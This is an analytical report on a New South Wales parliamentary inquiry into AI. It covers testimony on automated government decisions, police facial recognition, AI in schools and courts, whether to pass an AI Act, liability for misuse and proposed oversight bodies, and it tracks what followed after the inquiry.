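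The state had already had a milder case of its own. Revenue NSW automated its garnishee orders, which take money from debtors' bank accounts, and removed the human decision from the process. The Ombudsman investigated and recommended better information for debtors and stronger safeguards.

### Reliability, transparency and punishment

José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, a researcher who worked with Weatherall on the mapping, was sceptical of general demands for transparency. He compared a government system to an airport detector dog. Travellers care whether the dog is reliable, and nobody needs to look inside its brain to find out why it barked. He thought a rough explanation would be enough for most users, but that people who wanted to appeal should get more. He argued that disclosure beyond that could become paperwork that does nothing to improve the system.

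Weatherall replied that people would also want to know that somebody had tested the dogs, as they would with facial recognition. Weatherall thus accepted his point about reliability, but the reply implies that the public needs to see the test results. A dog's mistakes are also easier to detect than those of most software. When a dog barks, an officer can search the bag and soon learn whether the dog was right, but if a system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the mistake may stay hidden unless the person appeals.

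Despite their differences in the exchange, both supported having agencies add a few lines about their systems to their existing annual reports.

They also differed over automated penalties. Lawrence asked whether the law should ban them, citing robodebt and Britain's Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software to convict innocent branch managers. Bello y Villarino preferred to set a very high threshold instead. Developers of a punitive system would have to prove that it made fewer mistakes than the best human, while for other systems it might be enough to improve on current practice.

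Weatherall objected that the line between punitive and other decisions "isn't that simple". If an agency automates only the approvals for a living allowance, eligible people whom the software recognises are paid at once, while everyone else waits for an official. Unless the others have an equally quick and accessible route, the agency has in effect automated refusals too. She wanted the threshold to depend on what is at stake for the person. Her test is harder to write into law, but it addresses a loophole in his.

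Both recommended Canada's federal directive on automated decisions as a model. An agency there completes an impact assessment before it uses a system. The assessment places the system in one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. Bello y Villarino thought NSW could build something similar on its existing framework and put the requirements into government purchasing documents. He said hundreds of systems had been through the Canadian process, although Canada had published far fewer assessments. The directive's main advantage for NSW is that it covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, whether or not anyone would call it AI.

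### Police facial recognition

Boyd repeatedly raised police use of facial recognition technology, which she said had generated hundreds of leads. By her account, police had admitted at a budget hearing that they hadn't tested it for bias, but didn't regard this as a problem because a match was never the only evidence for a charge and a human was involved before any arrest.

Boyd told the lawyers' panel that a US study had found facial recognition technology 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify people of colour than white people. The range matches a 2019 evaluation of 189 algorithms by NIST, the US standards agency. In that evaluation the gap varied by algorithm, so the range doesn't show how the NSW system performs. Only testing that system can show this, which Bennett Moses explained would involve running it on a diverse set of faces and comparing the error rates. Reading the source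 code wouldn't reveal those rates.

The police defence addresses only part of Boyd's concern. A human check may prevent a wrongful arrest, but it happens after the software has flagged someone for police attention. If the software misidentifies members of one group more often, officers will contact more innocent people from that group, even if they never charge them.

Benjamin Kremer of the Bar Association thought much depended on why the technology was being used, according to NSW Parliament's transcript. He said using it to find someone already subject to a warrant was very different from recording everyone's movements and working backwards. Santow likewise rejected both a total ban and unrestricted use. He wanted prohibitions where the technology was least reliable and could do the most harm. His proposal stopped short of the pause that the two rights bodies wanted.

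Weatherall believed the mapping survey had gone to the police, but she had no information from them that she could share. Boyd therefore asked the Department of Customer Service whether police had simply assessed their own system and "ticked it off themselves as being not risky". The department, which ran the framework, took the question on notice and suggested that she ask the police. It did not tell her whether the system, one of the most controversial in the state, had been assessed under the framework.

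### Schools and courts

Witnesses gave conflicting evidence about which AI tools students could use in schools. Peter Derbyshire of the Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering welcomed a decision to allow tools like ChatGPT in public schools from 2024, but Amber Flohm of the Teachers Federation said ChatGPT was banned there. The education department was piloting its own chatbot, NSWEduChat, in 16 schools.

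Flohm was more worried about how commercial products entered schools. Schools had for years made many of their own purchasing decisions, so a vendor could "knock on the principal's door". She agreed when Labor's Cameron Murphy suggested that almost any product could reach a classroom, whether or not it protected privacy. She wanted the department to check products centrally. A national framework for AI in schools had existed since late 2023, but early research showed that teachers were unaware of it, and Flohm said it was too general for everyday use.

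The Bar Association proposed banning courts from using AI to replace or supplement a judge's discretion. Judges must give reasons, and people can appeal. Kremer knew of no Australian example of the practice, and his evidence of harm came from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of US sentencing. The Liberals' Jacqui Munro countered that human judges had flaws too, citing research that they were harsher before lunch. Kremer accepted that Parliament could relax the ban for a particular system, but he wanted the system properly tested first.

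### Reporting and review after the hearings

Miller wanted reporting to be compulsory. FST Media quoted him as agreeing with the researchers that voluntary reporting would not give a complete and continuing picture. Part of his argument was that people need to be able to see these systems to use their rights of review, as he told the University of Sydney.

A public register would help auditors, journalists and agencies that want to learn from each other. It would do less for people who receive decisions, because they are unlikely to search it for a system they have never heard of. Weatherall and colleagues therefore treated notice to the individual as a separate duty. They also warned that a register would take up the time of overstretched agencies, and that too broad a definition would make the important systems hard to find among trivial ones. They suggested varying the detail with the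 system's role, so that agencies might have to disclose more about enforcement software than about a data-collection tool. The Ombudsman's 2024 list was a large step forward, but it would soon go out of date without a duty to update it.

The AI Review Committee survived. When the government announced an Office for AI in 2025, iTnews' *NSW government unveils new Office for AI* reported that the office would sit alongside the committee. The framework has since become the AI Assessment Framework. The committee members named by the NSW Government included Rodney Smith, the police assistant commissioner in charge of State Intelligence Command, so the police take part in reviewing other agencies' projects. Under the rule the department described in 2024, the committee would see a police system only if the police themselves rated its remaining risk as mid-range or higher.

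## Testimony on regulation and new oversight bodies

Most witnesses accepted that existing law already governs much of what people do with AI. They disagreed about what Parliament should add to it and whether the additions should mention AI.

### The argument against an AI Act

On the Friday, the business groups argued that technology-neutral law, which regulates conduct or outcomes regardless of the tool used, already covers most of the harms AI can do. For example, a company that misleads its customers breaks consumer law whether it uses a salesperson or a chatbot. Where new rules were necessary, the groups wanted them to be risk-based (stricter for more dangerous uses) and consistent across the country. They had an obvious interest in this position because their members would have to comply with any new rules, but several witnesses without that interest took a similar one. Kimberlee Weatherall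 also warned against writing laws around particular technologies, though she thought existing law had gaps.

Lyria Bennett Moses gave the fullest reasons on the Monday for not making AI itself the target of regulation, according to NSW Parliament's transcript. She said AI was too poorly defined and changed too much. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved two days later, covers systems that "infer" how to produce their outputs. She doubted that anyone could reliably sort computer systems by this word, and wasn't even sure that it covered large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

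A poor definition of AI can leave harmful systems unregulated. The preamble to the EU AI Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and a similar definition could exclude a scheme like Robodebt, which harmed people using simple arithmetic. Definitions also date quickly. Bennett Moses said the Europeans had struggled to keep up with the technology throughout the drafting, and the final Act needed a separate set of duties for general-purpose models. She also expected companies to "innovate around a definition" if the AI label brought extra duties.

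Her historical example was weaker. She recalled a federal levy on digital tapes, meant to compensate the music industry for copying, and said that CDs later fell outside the scheme. But the levy applied to blank tapes, and it failed on constitutional grounds rather than because technology had moved on. The High Court struck it down in 1993 because Parliament had put a tax in a bill that also dealt with other matters.

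Bennett Moses accepted that some laws should name a technology. The law bans human cloning but not identical twins, because the ethical concern is about the method. She thought the same reasoning could justify a ban on leaving the decision to kill someone entirely to a machine.

Aaron Lane, a law lecturer at RMIT, agreed with most of this and said, "We don't need an AI Act." He particularly disliked requiring a licence to release a large language model, because established companies would lobby for tougher conditions to keep start-ups out. He also thought people would have to discover the law's "bright lines" through experiment. He compared AI to electricity, which people first used for lighting and later for refrigerators, and said nobody today could list what AI would be doing in 50 years.

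Kayleen Manwaring, a law academic at UNSW, then raised a serious difficulty for this approach. Private companies control much of the technology, and she said no government had been particularly effective at overcoming big tech's claims of commercial confidentiality. If companies can withhold the results, the public may not find out that an experiment has gone wrong.

Edward Santow gave the example of Trivago, a travel website that told users it helped them find the best hotel prices, although its algorithm gave weight to how much booking sites paid it. Australia's consumer regulator took the company to court under ordinary consumer law and won, and the court later imposed a penalty of $44.7 million. Santow used the case to answer Jason Potts, who had said that nobody would be able to explain why a large model did something. Investigators can test how a system behaves even if they can't question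 it like a human witness. The case also supports the business groups' argument, since the regulator didn't need an AI Act. But the regulator had to suspect a problem first and then pay for years of litigation.

### Bans and the gap analysis

The Bar Association wanted some AI-specific law as well as a review of existing law. Benjamin Kremer told the committee that the state should first ban a few clearly undesirable uses in every industry, since rules written for one sector at a time could leave gaps between them. Besides AI in judging, the list covered:

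- systems that manipulate or exploit people
- social scoring, which rates people and treats them differently as a result
- facial and other biometric recognition in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, or where there is a high risk to human rights

The proposed ban on manipulation would apply only to systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort someone's behaviour, and only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Approved therapy is exempt. Most advertising would therefore fall outside the ban, but Kremer thought it might cover a helpful tool that started to exploit people's psychological weaknesses, perhaps in gambling. He admitted that the concept was hard to define precisely and expected courts to develop it case by case, as they have with misleading conduct.

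Kremer drew on the EU Act's list of prohibited practices, but the Bar's list goes further. The EU Act generally treats AI that helps judges as high-risk, so courts can use it if they and the supplier meet duties such as testing and human oversight. It also allows many uses of biometrics on similar terms. Kremer accepted that his ban would need exceptions, such as using facial recognition at an airport to find a kidnapped person. The ban's effect on police work would depend largely on how broad Parliament made those exceptions.

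The Bar's second step was a regulatory gap analysis, a review of existing law to find where it fails to cover AI. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, wanted one too, and Bennett Moses described a similar approach in Switzerland. Taken together, their evidence suggests this method:

1. Start with a harm to prevent or a value to protect, such as fair treatment in hiring.
2. Apply the current law to a case involving AI, and ask whether the result is the one Parliament would want.
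3. Keep the law where it works, and amend it where the result is wrong or uncertain.
4. Write a rule specifically for AI only where a particular use creates a risk that the other laws can't deal with.

Kremer gave the example of a driverless taxi. Traffic law places duties on the driver, so Parliament would have to decide who takes on those duties when a taxi has no driver.

Paul Miller, the Ombudsman, described himself as "a sceptic" about an AI Act, but found gaps in administrative law, which controls how government makes decisions. A person's right to be heard means little if they don't know how the agency reached its decision. Judges developed the rule against bias for individual officials who have, or seem to have, a closed mind, and Miller wasn't sure it would cover an algorithm that systematically disadvantages a group. He asked whether the state would wait for "some terrible example"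 to work its way through the courts.

Miller also questioned whether agencies have the legal authority to automate their work. Unlike a citizen, an agency can do only what the law authorises. The state's Jury Act expressly lets the Sheriff select jurors with an automated tool, but most agencies rely on an implied power to use technology. He suggested that whenever an agency asks Parliament for a new function, members should ask whether it plans to automate it. If so, they could provide for the technology in the bill, along with safeguards such as testing or a right of appeal to a person.

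This was one of the most practical suggestions at the hearings because it needs neither a definition of AI nor a new body. It would also bring more decisions to Parliament's attention. The Ombudsman's research had found that few automated systems went to a minister for approval, let alone to Cabinet. But asking about new powers would not address the systems that agencies already run under existing powers.

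Rachel McCallum, chief executive of the Information and Privacy Commission, proposed changing the state's freedom of information law so that people could learn more about automated decisions. Her colleague Sonia Minutillo, the acting Privacy Commissioner, suggested a more formal requirement for privacy impact assessments, which trace where personal information goes and who can see it. McCallum warned against delaying these changes until Parliament had a complete package.

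Stephen Blanks of the Council for Civil Liberties wanted general principles and then separate laws for sectors such as education, transport and banking. He gave the example of cameras that watch drivers for signs of fatigue. An insurer or the police investigating a crash might want the footage. The car maker couldn't tell from a general duty to be fair and reasonable whether to hand it over, so Parliament would probably have to decide.

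By the end of the Monday hearing, the Bar Association, the Human Rights Commission and the Ombudsman had all called for a gap analysis. Agreeing on what to do with the results would be harder. Lane could support a review because he expected to find a few specific problems, while Blanks would probably expect many more.

### Foreign laws and national consistency

Stefan Hajkowicz of CSIRO told the committee to look at the EU Act "with a lot of interest", according to NSW Parliament's transcript. He didn't recommend copying it, although he said some of his colleagues thought the state almost could. While working on Australia's AI ethics framework, he and his colleagues found that countries, including China, had adopted very similar principles. The hard part was deciding what a principle such as accountability required in a particular case.

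Labor's Cameron Murphy worried that exporters could be shut out of markets with stricter rules. The concern is reasonable, but a local AI Act would only partly address it. The EU Act applies to any company that sells an AI system in Europe, wherever it is based, so a Sydney exporter must comply whatever New South Wales does. Similar rules at home might save the exporter from designing its product twice, but different rules would add to its costs, which is an argument for either matching the EU closely or not legislating.

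Brett McGrath of the Law Society contrasted the EU's detailed rules with Britain's approach, which left existing regulators to apply broad principles in their own sectors. He also urged members to watch California, where a state senator had introduced a bill the previous month that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to turn them off. McGrath thought this "kill switch" idea had not yet reached a bill. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and a year later signed a law that concentrates on disclosure.

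Switzerland is the better test of Bennett Moses's argument. In February 2025 its government decided to amend existing laws, mostly sector by sector, instead of proposing a general AI Act. This shows her approach is politically possible, but it is too early to know whether it protects people as well as the EU's.

Olga Ganopolsky, who chairs the Law Society's privacy and data law committee, warned that terms borrowed from another legal system come as "a package deal" with that system. McGrath explained that European law rests on individual rights that restrain governments, while Australian law leaves Parliament to set its own limits. The Bar's draft ban on facial recognition, for example, refers to a high risk to human rights, but New South Wales has no human rights Act setting out which rights a court should consider.

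Ganopolsky also said that regulators and others were holding more than 700 discussions about how to regulate AI. She offered to find the reference when the Liberals' Jacqui Munro asked for the list. Ganopolsky mainly asked for laws that fit together across Australia, which she called essential. Hajkowicz said companies were already asking him whether the NSW framework applied to them, whether Victoria would write another, or whether they should follow the federal one.

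### Who answers for misuse

Murphy asked Hajkowicz whether programmers should be liable if a self-driving car kills someone, and whether industrial manslaughter laws might apply to them. Hajkowicz replied that AI can't be held to account because it isn't a person, but that its creators can, and so can someone who misuses a system for a purpose it wasn't built for.

He cited a recent ruling against Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a customer the wrong information about fares. The airline tried to blame the chatbot, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay. This was a fairly easy case, because the same company put the chatbot on its website and sold the ticket.

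Labor's Stephen Lawrence asked about the harder problem of crime. He compared AI with Backpage, an American classified advertising site that people used for both legal and illegal purposes. He said prosecutors succeeded because the owners learned about the illegal uses and carried on. The company pleaded guilty in 2018, but in 2023 a jury deadlocked on most of the charges against one of its founders, so the precedent is less straightforward than he suggested.

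Lawrence distinguished the harm a developer can reasonably foresee when it releases a system from the harm it learns about later, when it may still be making money from it. Hajkowicz said the accountability principle in the national ethics framework covered the second situation, and that anyone who knows about the harm, or has good reason to know, should stop and fix it. But the framework is voluntary, so breaching it doesn't make anyone liable.

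Lawrence then asked about technology that someone gives away. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a criminal user once it learns what they are doing, but a developer that has published its model can't recall the copies. Potts pointed out on the Monday that many open models were already on people's devices and that no company controlled their use. Requiring developers to act on what they learn after release would therefore achieve little for published models, and the law would have to focus on what they could foresee before release.

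AI also complicates the question of criminal intent. Paul Lakatos of the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) imagined someone who asks ChatGPT to write a document and doesn't notice that it has added something false. That person may not have meant to deceive anyone. His colleague Lewis Rangott pictured a suspect telling the commission, "The computer did it," though ICAC had not yet had such a case. Lakatos thought it would be harder to attribute responsibility to anyone because a deliberate liar could make the same excuse.

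He also thought ICAC would probably need to investigate developers in some cases, such as when someone had deliberately built a biased program. When Lawrence asked how the law could stop investigators and prosecutors from deferring too much to AI, Lakatos suggested requiring a named person to sign for the disclosure of evidence. He conceded that this would identify who was responsible but might not undo a wrongful conviction.

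Kremer noted that the Bar's proposed bans would penalise sellers and users but would not compensate anyone they had injured. He said Parliament could add a right to sue, perhaps with strict liability, under which the injured person doesn't have to prove fault. Murphy asked who should pay when a private company automates a process with a biased system. McGrath mostly discussed robodebt, which was about government liability, so the committee learned little about the liability of private companies.

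### The case for and against new bodies

Jeremy Buckingham, the chair, asked the academics whether the state needed a new ministry to coordinate its response. None of them proposed a ministry as the main solution. Santow said that the Department of Customer Service already had the central role and that departments could coordinate better. Potts wanted something faster than a ministry, because agencies have little reason to share what they learn from AI projects. Lane suggested prizes for public servants who share what works.

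Abigail Boyd of the Greens was more concerned about expertise. She recalled the financial crisis, when regulators couldn't keep up with products that the banks understood, and complained that the state was spending heavily on IT consultants. The academics offered three ways to build expertise in the public sector:

- **In Parliament.** Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology hires people with science doctorates to advise members. Bennett Moses wanted a body that combined this kind of knowledge with the legal skill of a law reform commission.
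- **In an advisory body.** Sophie Farthing of the Human Technology Institute, Santow's research centre, wanted a permanent, independent source of advice for both government and regulators.
- **In the regulators.** Manwaring pointed to Britain's competition authority, which had recruited data scientists to help it keep up with the companies it regulates.

Manwaring's option puts the knowledge closest to the people who can act on it. But small state regulators would compete with one another, and with technology companies, for the same specialists. A shared advisory body would be cheaper, but it couldn't make anyone follow its advice.

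Blanks went further and asked for a statutory commissioner with power to oversee, regulate and investigate AI. The commissioner would cover state agencies and any private activity the state regulates. Buckingham asked whether anywhere else was creating such a role, and Blanks took the question on notice. McCallum preferred expanding the remit of existing integrity bodies and helping them work together.

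Miller thought clear standards would make his job easier. If agencies had to commission an independent bias test before launching a system, he could treat a missing test as maladministration. Without that rule, he would have to prove the system was biased, which takes much longer and needs technical skills his office was still building. A new commissioner without clear standards to enforce would have the same problem.

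On the Friday, the Tech Council argued for a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central team supports agencies that keep their own specialist responsibilities. It opposed having one part of government make all the decisions. Ian Oppermann regretted the loss of the central expert group, but such a group could fit this model if it took only the hardest cases. Robert Borsak, the deputy chair, suggested routine audits by the Auditor-General. The Auditor-General already has the independence that a new office would have to establish, but an audit usually finds a problem after the system has affected people.

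The committee recommended a Chief AI Officer, a standing parliamentary committee on AI and an Office of AI. None of the academics, lawyers, rights bodies or integrity agencies who appeared on the Monday asked for the first two. The commissioner Blanks proposed was closest to an Office of AI, but he wanted an independent regulator, and an office inside government is much weaker.

### What followed

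The government agreed in principle in October 2024 to investigate setting up an AI office. InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office* reported in 2025 that the minister for digital government, Jihad Dib, had announced one. Santow became the first independent chair of the 16-member AI Review Committee. His appointment partly addresses the concern about agencies judging their own projects, but he can review only projects that reach him.

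A federal Senate committee reached a different conclusion from most of the NSW witnesses. iTnews reported in *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* that the committee called for a dedicated law on high-risk uses across the whole economy, with a list of examples that Parliament could leave open-ended. A list of uses avoids some of Bennett Moses's objections, but the law would still have to define AI. The federal government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024 but dropped that approach in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relies mainly on existing laws and regulators. In its response to the Senate committee, tabled on 1 April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) compared AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

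The table compares the NSW committee's main proposals on law and oversight with the testimony and later events. The descriptions in the first two rows come from NSW Parliament's media release.

| Proposal | Testimony | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent governance of AI | Finlay, McGrath, Ganopolsky and the business groups wanted consistency across Australia | Federal, state and territory ministers had agreed a national framework for AI in government in June 2024, a month before the report |
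| Partnerships with academics, industry and other experts | Potts suggested short joint projects with universities; Farthing wanted permanent independent advice | An academic, Santow, now chairs the AI Review Committee |
| Regulatory gap analysis | Kremer, Finlay and Miller supported it; Ganopolsky thought the discussion had to be broader | The federal decision to rely on existing laws makes any gaps in them more important |
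| Joint standing committee on AI | Bennett Moses suggested expert advice for Parliament, but not a committee | A federal audit committee recommended a similar body for the national parliament, according to GovTech Review's *Audit Committee recommends whole-of-government framework for AI use* |
| Chief AI Officer, with AI officers in agencies | No request from Monday's academics, lawyers, rights bodies or integrity agencies | The federal public service decided in November 2025 that its own agencies should appoint chief AI officers |
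| Office of AI | Blanks wanted a stronger, statutory commissioner; the Tech Council and Oppermann warned against relying on a central body | The state government announced its Office for AI in 2025 |
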